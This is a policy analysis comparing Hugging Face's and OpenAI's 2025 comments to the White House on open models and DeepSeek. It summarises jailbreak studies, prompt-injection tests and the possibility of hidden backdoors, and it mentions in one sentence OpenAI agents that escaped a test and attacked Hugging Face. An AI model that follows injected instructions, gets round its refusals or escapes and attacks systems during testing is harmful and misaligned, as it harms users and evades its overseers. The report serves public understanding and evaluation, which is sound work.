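# Hugging Face and OpenAI on open models and Chinese models in their 2025 comments on the US AI Action Plan

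## The 2025 request for comments and the release of DeepSeek R1

In February 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on a national plan for artificial intelligence (AI). More than 10,000 people and organisations replied, including two American companies, Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face runs an online library of AI models that anyone can download, while OpenAI makes ChatGPT and does not release its best models for download. Hugging Face argued that open models are a source of American strength. OpenAI warned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was controlled by the Chinese state and posed a risk. DeepSeek had released R1, a strong model that anyone could download, less than two months earlier, so by March it was hard to argue about open models without also arguing about Chinese ones.

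### The order and the request

Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety the same day. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025), which commits the United States to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gives the president's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. The order offers almost no guidance on what the plan should contain and does not mention open models, China or exports.

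The White House sought comments through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared on 6 February with a deadline of 15 March. Anyone could submit up to 15 pages proposing policies for the plan to prioritize. The notice lists some twenty possible topics, including open source development and export controls.

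The comments were not binding. The government promised only to consider them, and under the terms of its notice, none could be treated as the basis of a contract. Respondents also had to agree that officials could reuse their text without attribution. If a passage in the finished plan resembles a company's comment, there may be no record of its source, so claims about who influenced the plan are mostly guesses based on similarity.

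NITRD (2025), the federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses on 24 April. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 from companies, nonprofits, academics and other organisations. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of them worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work. The White House left copyright out of the advisory plan it issued in July, which suggests that the number of responses had little influence.

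### What the two companies sell

Hugging Face benefits from good open models whichever country they come from. Developers publish and download models on its site, and it earns money from businesses through paid plans and partnerships. R1 brought it some of this business directly. DeepSeek published the model on Hugging Face's site. Within two weeks, the computer maker Dell had announced a product, in partnership with Hugging Face, for running R1 on customers' own premises, according to *Open-R1*, a progress report from Hugging Face's engineers.

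OpenAI sells access to models that stay on servers it controls. Customers subscribe to ChatGPT or pay by the amount of text to use a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. When OpenAI wrote to the White House, it had not released an open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. A free model of similar quality to OpenAI's paid ones is therefore a direct threat to its sales. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, a rival that also sells access to closed models, addressed this threat in its comment.

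Each company recommended policies that would have helped its own business. That doesn't make either company wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence from other sources.

### What DeepSeek released

R1 came out on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration. It is a reasoning model, a language model that writes out lengthy working before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made it. The researchers gave an earlier DeepSeek model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and had it attempt each one 16 times. Automatic checks scored the attempts, mainly on whether the final answer was right, and training made the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above the average of the 16. The researchers supplied no human examples of good reasoning at this stage. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American school students, rose from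 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English, so the researchers added several thousand worked examples and further rounds of training to produce R1.

In its release note, DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with OpenAI-o1", OpenAI's own reasoning model, and as "fully open-source". The second description can be misread because people use "open" to mean at least two different things.

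Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and modify the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. R1 qualifies because DeepSeek published it under the MIT licence, which permits nearly any use, including commercial use. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training methods. R1 is not fully open because DeepSeek outlined its training recipe, as Fortune (2025) reported, but did not release the recipe itself or the datasets. Hugging Face's engineers started the Open-R1 project to rebuild these missing pieces.

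Engineers on the same project downloaded six smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside R1, ran them on a standard mathematics test, and got scores within about three and a half percentage points of the ones DeepSeek had reported. With only the weights, outsiders could check what the models can do but not what data they had been trained on.

DeepSeek made those six models by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. It had R1 produce worked answers and trained smaller models on them. Some of the smaller models were based on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and others on Llama, from the American company Meta. The largest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, therefore derives from both an American model and a Chinese one. It counts as Chinese if models are classified by developer, but anyone drafting a restriction would have to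 decide how to treat such cases, and there are many. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, notes in his IAPP article *DeepSeek and the China data question* that a search for R1 on Hugging Face returns over 1,000 derivative models, including unsafe variants that can run arbitrary code when a user loads them.

DeepSeek's terms allow anyone to distil R1. By early February, the press was speculating about whether DeepSeek had itself trained on OpenAI's outputs, as the Open-R1 engineers noted at the time.

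### Where the user's data goes

Suppose a law firm in Ohio wants R1 to summarise a client's contract.

DeepSeek's app is a hosted service, so if someone at the firm pastes the contract into it, the text goes to the provider's servers, where the model runs. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, and in the privacy policy in force when Hugging Face and OpenAI wrote their comments, it told users that it stored the information it collected on servers in the People's Republic of China (DeepSeek, 2025). It also reserved the right to train its models on what users typed and, in some circumstances, to share their information with law enforcement and public authorities.

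If the firm downloads R1's weights and runs them on a server in Ohio, the contract goes only to that server, and DeepSeek never receives it. According to Christakis, self-hosting removes the exposure to Chinese security laws that could compel disclosure, as well as any reliance on DeepSeek's own security. A small caveat is that R1's official configuration prompts the user to allow code that comes with the model to run, so a careful firm would read that code first.

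Most law firms would do neither. R1 is so large that the Open-R1 engineers needed two servers, each with eight Nvidia H100 chips, to fit it in memory. A firm without such machines could rent R1 from an American provider. Amazon, Together AI and Fireworks AI all offered it within two weeks of its release. This is also a hosted service, but the contract goes to the American provider. American developers also build apps that send users' requests to DeepSeek's servers through its API, and users may see no mention of DeepSeek on the screen. DeepSeek's privacy policy leaves it to the developer to tell users how the app handles their data.

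Where users' data goes depends on who operates the server, not on where the model was made. Running DeepSeek's R1 on an American server therefore addresses the worry about data, but not the worry about content, because the weights are the same everywhere. If DeepSeek's training taught R1 to repeat official Chinese positions, or left it easy to trick into harmful answers, the American copy will behave the same way.

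### Why Washington took alarm

The United States had for some years restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China to slow Chinese progress. R1 looked like evidence that the restrictions were not working, or not working well enough. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, said R1 came close to one of the best American models, and it was giving R1 away. It also offered the model through its API for $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is slightly less than a word). The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Technology shares fell sharply a week after the release, but steadied or recovered within days.

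People drew opposite conclusions from R1 about the chip controls. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took it as a reason to strengthen them. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in its own comment to the White House that the existing controls hurt American firms without slowing China much. R1 alone doesn't show which view is right, because nobody can observe what DeepSeek would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

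The app raised a separate, more familiar worry. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese-made DeepSeek AI model records extensive online user data*, fear of the Chinese government obtaining Americans' personal details had been a key factor in the Biden administration's attempt to ban TikTok. DeepSeek's app was also popular and kept its data in China. Governments from Washington to Canberra barred it from official devices. These bans address the law firm's first case, the app, but they don't stop an American company from running R1 on its own machines, and they don't change the competition with American models.

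### The AI diffusion rule

OpenAI framed its proposals about other countries in terms of an export regulation that was only two months old. On 13 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department issued what people soon called the AI diffusion rule. Its main purpose was to stop China from obtaining advanced American chips through third countries. It divided the world into three tiers:

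- Tier 1 consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, among them Australia, Canada, France and Germany. They could buy advanced chips essentially without limit.
- Tier 2 took in most of the world. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, needed no licence, but the department capped the total computing power that each country could import. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a category in which most shipments could proceed and the restrictions fell on very large projects.
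- Tier 3 consisted of countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The existing ban on selling them such chips remained.

The rule also covered model weights for the first time. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the control applied to certain advanced closed-weight models but not to open-weight models. An American company could therefore still publish a model for anyone to download, including in Tier 3 countries, even if the weights of a comparable closed model needed protection.

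Exporters did not have to comply with the rule until 15 May, and the department was taking comments on it up to that date. In March, the rule had been issued but a new administration might still rewrite it, and the big AI companies all asked for changes. *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025) compares their requests. OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries in Tier 1, and OpenAI wanted countries to commit to "democratic AI principles" before they could enter. Anthropic wanted tighter limits on Tier 2. Google objected to the burden on American cloud providers. In May, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

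The rule governed exports from the United States, so it did not affect whether an American or French company could download R1. OpenAI proposed using the rule's tiers as a basis for restricting Chinese models, which would have given the tiers a new purpose.

### Other commenters

Many other respondents shared Hugging Face's support for open models. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for AI research and policy, argued that broad restrictions on open models would leave more of the world dependent on Chinese ones. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition of companies and research institutions, asked the government not to impose export controls on open models, and counted a model as open if its weights were public under a permissive licence. R1 meets that definition but not the stricter one in the Open Source Initiative's *OSI and Apereo Foundation Respond to White House on AI Action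 Plan* (2025), which also requires the complete training code and detailed information about the data. Anthropic, like OpenAI, warned about R1, but mainly because it gave out information about biological weapons even to users who expressed harmful intent. Perhaps the most unusual proposal came from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. According to Just Security's round-up of the comments, it suggested that the United States quickly release its own modified versions of Chinese open models, with the censorship removed.

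## Hugging Face's case that open models are an American advantage

In a comment sent to the White House on 14 March 2025, Hugging Face (2025) argued that American AI rests on published research and shared software, that open models have caught up with commercial ones on some tasks, and that the government should help open developers get the computing power and data they lack. Hugging Face staff members Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Irene Solaiman signed the comment.

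VentureBeat described Hugging Face's case as a claim that open development "may be America's strongest competitive advantage". Hugging Face itself wrote that the United States "must lead in open-source AI and open science". That could mean that openness already favours America or that America has to invest to make it do so, and the submission contains some of both arguments.

Hugging Face's comment never mentions China or DeepSeek, and R1 appears only in the name of the company's Open R1 project. The company did not ask the government to restrict models by nationality or to favour open developers at the expense of closed ones. It called open and proprietary work "complementary", much as OpenAI called open versus closed a "false choice". Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Meta all publish models on Hugging Face's site, so it had little reason to antagonise closed developers.

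### What Hugging Face asked for

Hugging Face grouped its requests under three pillars: open ecosystems, efficient adoption, and security and standards.

The first pillar is mostly about computing and data. Hugging Face wanted the government to complete and expand the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computers, datasets and tools. It also wanted the government to set aside part of all publicly funded computing for open-source projects. It warned that publishers were signing licensing deals with closed developers for hundreds of millions of dollars, and that good data now cost about as much as the computing needed to train a leading model, or more. Small open developers can't afford that, so Hugging Face asked for public investment in open datasets, including digitised library collections, and for tax incentives for organisations that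 contribute to public data repositories.

Under the second pillar, Hugging Face asked for research into smaller models that need less energy, and for federal standards for measuring and reporting efficiency, citing the Energy Star label as an example. It also wanted agencies to train staff to evaluate the AI systems they buy.

Hugging Face gave no dollar figure for any of these requests, so it is hard to judge whether they would have been large enough to matter.

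### The security argument

In its third pillar, Hugging Face compared AI with ordinary software, where security teams list every component in a product so that they can trace a flaw to its source. It argued that documenting a model's training could serve the same purpose. Fully open models allow the most thorough tracing because investigators can examine the training data and methods, which could support security certification in critical settings.

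Hugging Face also argued that an organisation can run an open-weight model on an air-gapped machine, which has no connection to outside networks, so the model cannot send the user's data anywhere.

A defence contractor could run R1 on an air-gapped machine without leaking a document, but could not inspect its training data for signs that someone had taught it to write insecure code. Hugging Face's argument therefore favours a fully open model over R1, regardless of where either was made. The company came close to saying this in a blog summary, *Response to the White House AI Action Plan RFI* (2025), which recommends "prioritizing adoption of the most transparent systems".

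Inspection has practical limits, though. OLMo 2, a fully open model that Hugging Face cited, was trained on a collection of 3.9 trillion tokens. Nobody can read that much text, so investigators have to know roughly what they are looking for. The submission also does not discuss misuse. Anthropic's complaint about R1 and biological weapons could apply to any open model, and a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

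### The 2,000-fold multiplier

Hugging Face's submission describes an "estimated 2000x multiplier effect" from open systems, meaning that $4 billion of investment could generate $8 trillion in value for the companies that use the results.

These figures match a 2024 Harvard working paper, *The Value of Open Source Software*, by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. Open-source software is usually free, so its value can't be calculated by multiplying price by quantity. As The Decoder explains, the economists estimated two costs instead. Rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company had to write its own version of each package it uses, the total would be $8.8 trillion, about 2,120 times as much.

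The ratio is large because the economists got the second number by multiplying the cost of rewriting each package by an estimate of how many companies use it. If a package costs $1 million to write and 2,000 companies use it, having every company write it would cost $2 billion. The ratio for that package is 2,000, the number of companies using it. Across all the packages, the ratio is the average number of companies using each one, with expensive packages counting for more.

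The working paper's ratio is a good measure of how widely companies share software, but it isn't a return on investment, because it covers only packages that had already succeeded. Someone who funds new open projects will also pay for many that nobody adopts.

The $8.8 trillion also depends on an unlikely scenario in which, if open-source software vanished, each company would write its own replacement, though most would buy one. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, points out that the economists tried the alternative in an appendix. They supposed that one firm recreated each package and sold it, and the value came to $177 million. That seems much too low, since it is less than the cost of writing the software once. But the two estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption about what companies would do.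 Even the economists' main method gives a wide range, which the Linux Foundation's *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* reports as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion.

The ratio is also hard to apply to AI models because a useful software package can last for decades, while Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. Few companies would train their own large model if open ones disappeared, because they could pay OpenAI or Google for access. The savings also go to users worldwide, so even a correct ratio would not measure an American advantage.

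Nagle and Daniel Yue have since studied AI models directly. They compared the prices and performance of open and closed models and concluded that switching to open ones could save businesses billions of dollars a year, according to ITPro's *Open source AI models are cheaper than closed source competitors*. They estimated savings of $24.8 billion for 2025. That estimate is a much better basis for Hugging Face's economic argument than the $8 trillion in its submission, but it is about 320 times smaller.

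### OlympicCoder and OLMo 2

Hugging Face offered two models as proof that open research can match commercial systems.

The first was its own OlympicCoder. Hugging Face claims in one passage of the submission that the model beats the latest version of Anthropic's Claude on "complex math questions", and in another that it beats Claude 3.7 at coding. Only the coding claim is right. Hugging Face had announced OlympicCoder three days before the submission, with results on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. Its engineers had each model write 50 programs for every part of every problem, chose which ones to submit under rules close to the contest's, and graded them with the contest's full set of tests. Mounish V (2025), in *Does Hugging Face's 7B Model Beat Claude 3.7?*, gives the scores as 129 for the smaller OlympicCoder,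 93 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 137 for R1.

A model small enough to run on a good home computer beat a leading commercial one, but on the kind of problem its makers had trained it for, and none of the 40 or so models they tested would have won a medal. The skill was also narrow. When the engineers asked one of their models for the capital of Switzerland, it stopped reasoning at length and behaved like the model they had started from.

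That starting model was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to Hugging Face's *Model Card for OlympicCoder-7B*. Hugging Face trained it further on nearly 100,000 solutions that R1 wrote to programming problems. OlympicCoder is therefore an American model derived from two Chinese ones. DeepSeek did the reverse when it built on an American model by training Llama on R1's answers.

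None of this appears in the submission. OlympicCoder is good evidence that openness lets a small team build a competitive model within weeks, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had already done the expensive work and released it for free. But it does little to show American strength. If anything, it shows how much American developers had come to rely on Chinese models by March 2025.

OLMo 2 is the better example, though Hugging Face described it wrongly. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released the largest version the day before Hugging Face sent its comment. Hugging Face wrote that it matched OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model. Ai2's *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) doesn't compare the two. It reports that OLMo 2 outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which are older and weaker than o1-mini. Hugging Face may have confused the two "mini" models, or confused OLMo 2 with the larger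 OlympicCoder, which had beaten o1-mini on the IOI problems. It repeated the error in its blog summary five days after sending the comment, and VentureBeat then repeated it too.

With the right comparison, OLMo 2 still supports part of Hugging Face's case. Ai2 published the data, code and weights, and reported performance similar to Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B for a third of the training cost. Ai2 trained OLMo 2 on a Google Cloud system with 1,280 Nvidia H100 chips, eight in each of 160 servers. Few universities have that much hardware, which is a reason to take the request for public computing seriously.

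### Chinese models take the lead

A year after the submission, the three people who wrote it and a colleague, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, published a survey of activity on Hugging Face's site. They found that China had passed the United States in monthly and total downloads, and that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the previous year. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* dates that year from February 2025 to February 2026 and gives the American share as 36.5%. The 41% figure describes an earlier period, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, was still using it in August 2026, according to *American models broke into Hugging Face* (Stan, 2026).

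A different study gives much lower shares. According to Voronoi (2025), researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese models had 17.1% of downloads in the year to August 2025, and American models 15.8%. The shares most likely differ because the two studies use different totals as the denominator. Individuals and groups with no clear home country account for about half of all downloads on the site, and leaving them out makes every country's share larger. The comparison between the two countries hardly changes, with the Chinese share 12% larger than the American one in the first study and 8% larger in the second.

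According to *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, Chinese models had overtaken American ones by August 2025, and their lead in total downloads had grown to more than 400 million by March 2026.

It is less clear how well these numbers measure use. A download is a request for a model's files, so using R1 through DeepSeek's app or an American company that hosts it doesn't add to the count. An automated testing system that fetches the same small model every night adds hundreds of downloads a year. Hugging Face acknowledges that such systems inflate the figures for small models. Half of all downloads are of models with about 400 million parameters or fewer, a tiny fraction of R1's size. Almost half of all downloads are of just 200 models, out of more than two million.

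Recent download totals are a reason for more caution. Fortune (2026) reported that Alibaba's models had over 3 billion downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's and 227 million for Meta's in 2026. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre and colleagues counted only 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models over the five years to August 2025. Use has grown quickly, but some of the difference probably comes from automated downloads or different ways of counting.

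Derivative models are better evidence because each one took someone at least a little work to make. According to Hugging Face's summer 2026 figures, which Constellation Research quotes, developers had made 151,448 models from Qwen, 2.6 times as many as from all of Meta's models. Some are only compressed copies, but others, like OlympicCoder, are new products.

### Who uses them

Scientific papers are more direct evidence of who has chosen which model. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million papers for language models that researchers had used, not just mentioned. Papers that relied on a single model family are the most informative, because the researchers had to pick one. In 2023, 80.9% of these papers used OpenAI's GPT models. By the first half of 2026, GPT's share had fallen to 44.2%, while Qwen's had risen to 22.0%. Meta's Llama had 8.6%, down from 12.0%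 in 2025.

Much of Qwen's rise took place in China. After adjusting for date and field, Dunivin estimated that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. In the second group, 18.5% of papers used an open-weight model from somewhere else. Among scientists outside China, Chinese models had grown from almost nothing in 2023 to a substantial minority. These estimates are rough, because Dunivin could identify an author's country for only about 40% of the 2026 papers that used Qwen alone.

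Evidence on business use is more limited. Nagle and Yue used data from OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, and found that closed models had about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue there in mid-2025. Tunguz reports a later snapshot in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, in which open-weight models had reached 69.1% of the text processed. However, MIT Sloan notes that OpenRouter handles only about 1% of global spending on running AI models, and that its customers can switch models unusually easily. Neither usage figure separates Chinese models from American ones. Nolan (2026) reports in *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that more companies are becoming receptive to Chinese models as these catch up with closed American ones.

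### Silos, and two ways to read the data

Delangue attributes China's lead to its developers sharing what they learn, while American labs are "building in silos" (Quartz, 2026). He said this in a television interview on 3 August 2026, weeks after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face, and added that China might lead at the frontier, not just in open models, by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Stan observes that this is a convenient view for a company whose business is hosting open models.

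The record supports part of this argument. After R1, Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or nine-fold. But the ATOM Project's *Towards fully open models for US research & industry* counts around 20 labs releasing good open models in each country. The American models tend to be smaller and have more restrictive licences. The main difference is that the leading American companies keep their best models closed, and they have not yet lost their lead by doing so. When Delangue spoke, Chinese open models were still catching up with closed American ones.

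One reading of the data is that they refute Hugging Face's argument. If openness favoured America, American models should have gained as open models spread. Instead, Llama's share of new derivative models fell from nearly half in autumn 2024 to 15% by August 2025, while Qwen's rose above 40%. Publishing a model helps anyone who can use it, including foreign competitors, and developers will switch to a better model from any country.

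The other reading is that Hugging Face was right about the need to invest. The ATOM Project, whose appeal Delangue signed, argues that America lost its lead because too few of its labs had the means and the will to release strong open models. It calls for several labs, each with more than 10,000 advanced chips, to train open models. On this view, China's success confirms that open models are worth leading in and shows that a country loses its lead when it leaves their development to others.

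The first reading is right that openness did not keep American developers ahead, and the submission doesn't explain why it would have. The second is plausible but untested, since we can't tell from download counts what public investment would have achieved. It also treats the submission as more of a warning than it was. In March 2025, Hugging Face wrote of "continuing to lead", as if the lead were secure. The ATOM Project's warning about China came that August, when the two countries' leading developers were already level at around 300 million downloads each.

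American users gain from openness even as American developers lose ground. A start-up in Texas that adapts Qwen, as Hugging Face did to make OlympicCoder, gets a capable model for free. Whether that counts as an American advantage depends on how risky it is to build on a Chinese model, which Hugging Face's submission does not discuss.

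## OpenAI's case that DeepSeek is a state-controlled risk

OpenAI (2025) sent its comment to the White House on 13 March, a day before Hugging Face sent its own. Chris Lehane, the company's vice president of global affairs, signed it. In most of the 15 pages, OpenAI asked for measures to help American developers, including protection from state AI laws, the right to train on copyrighted work, faster construction of data centres and easier sales to government. It cited DeepSeek mainly as a reason to grant these requests. OpenAI wrote that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) was determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030, and that R1 showed the American lead was narrowing. It added that the race would be "effectively over" if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American ones could not.

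OpenAI devoted one paragraph to the case against DeepSeek itself. It compared the company to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and chips, and called it "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". It warned that the Chinese state could demand users' data and force DeepSeek to manipulate its models, and that these models help more readily with crime. In its proposals, OpenAI added the risk of intellectual property theft.

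### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI wanted to keep the AI diffusion rule's three tiers of countries but move many more countries into Tier 1, which had the freest access to American chips. In return, security requirements for data centres in those countries "could include" bans on Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's AI chips, and on Chinese models "that violate user privacy and create security risks". Data centres in Tier 2 might have faced the same bans, because OpenAI suggested selling them advanced chips if they met Tier 1 security requirements.

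Press reports made OpenAI's request sound broader than it was. OpenAI did not ask for a DeepSeek ban in governments, militaries and intelligence services, although TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* said it wanted one. The closest item in OpenAI's list would stop data centres from dealing with the military and intelligence services of Tier 3 countries. The summary that OpenAI (2025) posted on its website the same day mentions neither DeepSeek nor a ban on models.

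The wording was vague, though, and could cover all Chinese models or only those that violate privacy. Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch pointed out at the time that "models" could mean DeepSeek's hosted service, its downloadable weights or both. If the law firm in Ohio rents R1 from Amazon, a ban on DeepSeek's hosted service would not affect the firm. A ban on the weights would force Amazon to take R1 down if the ban applied in the United States as well as in allied countries. OpenAI left that unclear too.

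OpenAI also made a milder request, that the government test foreign models for back doors and "malign influence". It did not want to restrict open models in general. It argued that making them available to developers abroad would strengthen America's advantage, and that controls on weights, "if any", should help American models spread at the expense of Chinese ones. In August 2025 it released its own open-weight model, gpt-oss.

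### "State-subsidized" and "state-controlled"

OpenAI cited no evidence for either description.

In March 2025 there was little public evidence for OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek was state-subsidised. TechRadar noted that DeepSeek belonged to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, though private ownership doesn't rule out tax breaks or cheap electricity. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a group of internet policy scholars, flatly denied that DeepSeek was state-subsidised, but gave no more evidence than OpenAI had. OpenAI came closest to an argument when it mentioned China's "concerted state support for critical industries", but by that standard a great many Chinese companies would be state-subsidised. OpenAI hoped for similar help itself, and in the same submission endorsed federal loans, tax credits and guaranteed purchases to pay for American data centres.

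OpenAI's description of DeepSeek as "state-controlled" is partly right. Chinese law can compel DeepSeek to hand over data, as it can other companies in China. Nobody has shown that the state owns DeepSeek or directs its work. TechRadar found no direct evidence of government control. Futurism's *Controlled Opposition* reached the same view, but reported that the government now guards the company closely as a matter of national security.

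In September 2026, 18 months after OpenAI's submission, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek and five other companies of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than state control. The agencies had good reason to publish any stronger evidence, though they may know more than they published. The public evidence supports only a narrower claim, that DeepSeek is a private company which the Chinese state can compel.

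### User data

OpenAI was right that DeepSeek's app poses a data risk, but wrong to extend that claim to the model's weights, which the Ohio firm can run without sending DeepSeek any data. The Internet Governance Project accused OpenAI of conflating the two, and OpenAI's wording supports the accusation, since it counted R1's being "freely available" as part of the threat to privacy. The US government relies on this distinction when the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, downloads Chinese weights from Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls.

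Data can still leak from a self-hosted model in another way. An AI agent is a model that acts for its user, for example by reading email and running programs. An attacker can hide instructions in an email that the agent will read. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, from September 2025, reports that agents built on an updated R1 were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent out phishing emails and users' login details. An agent built on R1 could therefore leak a client's contract from a server in Ohio, though the contract would go to whoever planted the instructions rather than to DeepSeek.

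### Manipulated weights

Running R1 on an American server does not protect against manipulated weights. OpenAI said the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate the weights, but did not allege that DeepSeek had done so. CAISI's main findings on DeepSeek include weak security and political bias, but not a back door. That is only mildly reassuring, since a back door could stay hidden until someone used a particular trigger phrase.

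CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading CCP narratives as American models did. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself, so the bias is in the models and not just in a filter on DeepSeek's app.

The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. A phone network depends on its supplier for updates and repairs, so Beijing could order the supplier to misuse that access years after the sale. Downloaded weights do not change, so Beijing would have to order the manipulation before DeepSeek published a model. A firm that keeps its copy of R1 is safe from later orders, but the risk returns with each new version it installs. OpenAI limited its warning to critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses, which seems reasonable because a hidden flaw would do the most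 damage there and nobody can rule one out.

### Help with crime

OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek's models "more willingly" explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud, and linked to a test by Singer, Karbasi and colleagues at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful behaviours. For each one, they used an automatic program to search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusal. They found a jailbreak for DeepSeek's R1 in all 50 cases, and the whole test cost less than $50.

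Some American models did almost as badly. Meta's Llama 3.1 responded to harmful prompts in 96% of cases, while OpenAI's o1-preview did so in 26%, according to Futurism. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives 36% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A reader commenting under Cisco's post said that ChatGPT had scored 86%.

Llama and R1 differed by two of the 50 prompts. R1 was easy to jailbreak in the test, but so were an American open-weight model and one of OpenAI's own. The test also doesn't support OpenAI's explanation that R1's behaviour reflects the CCP's attitude to American IP. Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have weakened its safeguards. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* blames the CCP's desire for speed, but a private company in a hurry could have produced the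 same model.

Later tests give OpenAI's case stronger support. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. One of those American models, gpt-oss, also has open weights, which suggests that a developer can release weights without leaving the safeguards this weak.

DeepSeek had not fixed the problem by 2026. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, found that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. But with three simple kinds of jailbreak, they succeeded at least 98% of the time in every area they tested, including biological weapons and cyberattacks. One of the three was a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

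Other Chinese developers have done better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the strongest open-weight model available in June 2026. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even with a public jailbreak, and none of the published hijacking attacks worked on it. But it answered sensitive biology questions far more often than American models did, and it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack from a known software flaw.

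CAISI tested the American models with all their makers' filters and the Chinese models without any, as a self-hosting user would run them. This fairly compares what people use, but it exaggerates the difference between the models themselves. Cisco researchers Conley and Chang (2026) found in *Proprietary Problems* that leading closed models also give way under repeated attacks, and they cautioned against relying on scores from single prompts.

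Anyone who has a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing requests. This is true of both gpt-oss and R1, so the danger from an open-weight model depends heavily on what it can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that this model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempted cyberattacks without refusing but was much worse at them than the best American models. In 41 tasks, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the American models, with their outer safeguards off, achieved 20 times on average.

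The gap may be closing. In August, Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, trailed only two American models on the same test, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the cybersecurity risk. That delay does not fit OpenAI's picture of Chinese developers as indifferent to misuse. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning about open-weight models that are good at hacking, a concern that would apply to an American model too.

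Running R1 on an American server clearly does not remove this harm. But the law firm in Ohio will not ask R1 for help with identity fraud, and a fraudster can run the weights on any suitable machine. Banning the weights from data centres in allied countries would do little to stop criminals.

### Intellectual property and distillation

OpenAI did not explain how a Chinese model creates a risk of IP theft. It listed the ban among measures to protect American technology in foreign data centres, so it may have feared that Chinese products would steal chip designs or the weights of American models stored there. Networking equipment could plausibly do this, but a model can't copy files unless someone connects it to them. Models therefore pose this risk mainly when they run as agents with wide access, and the operator can limit that access.

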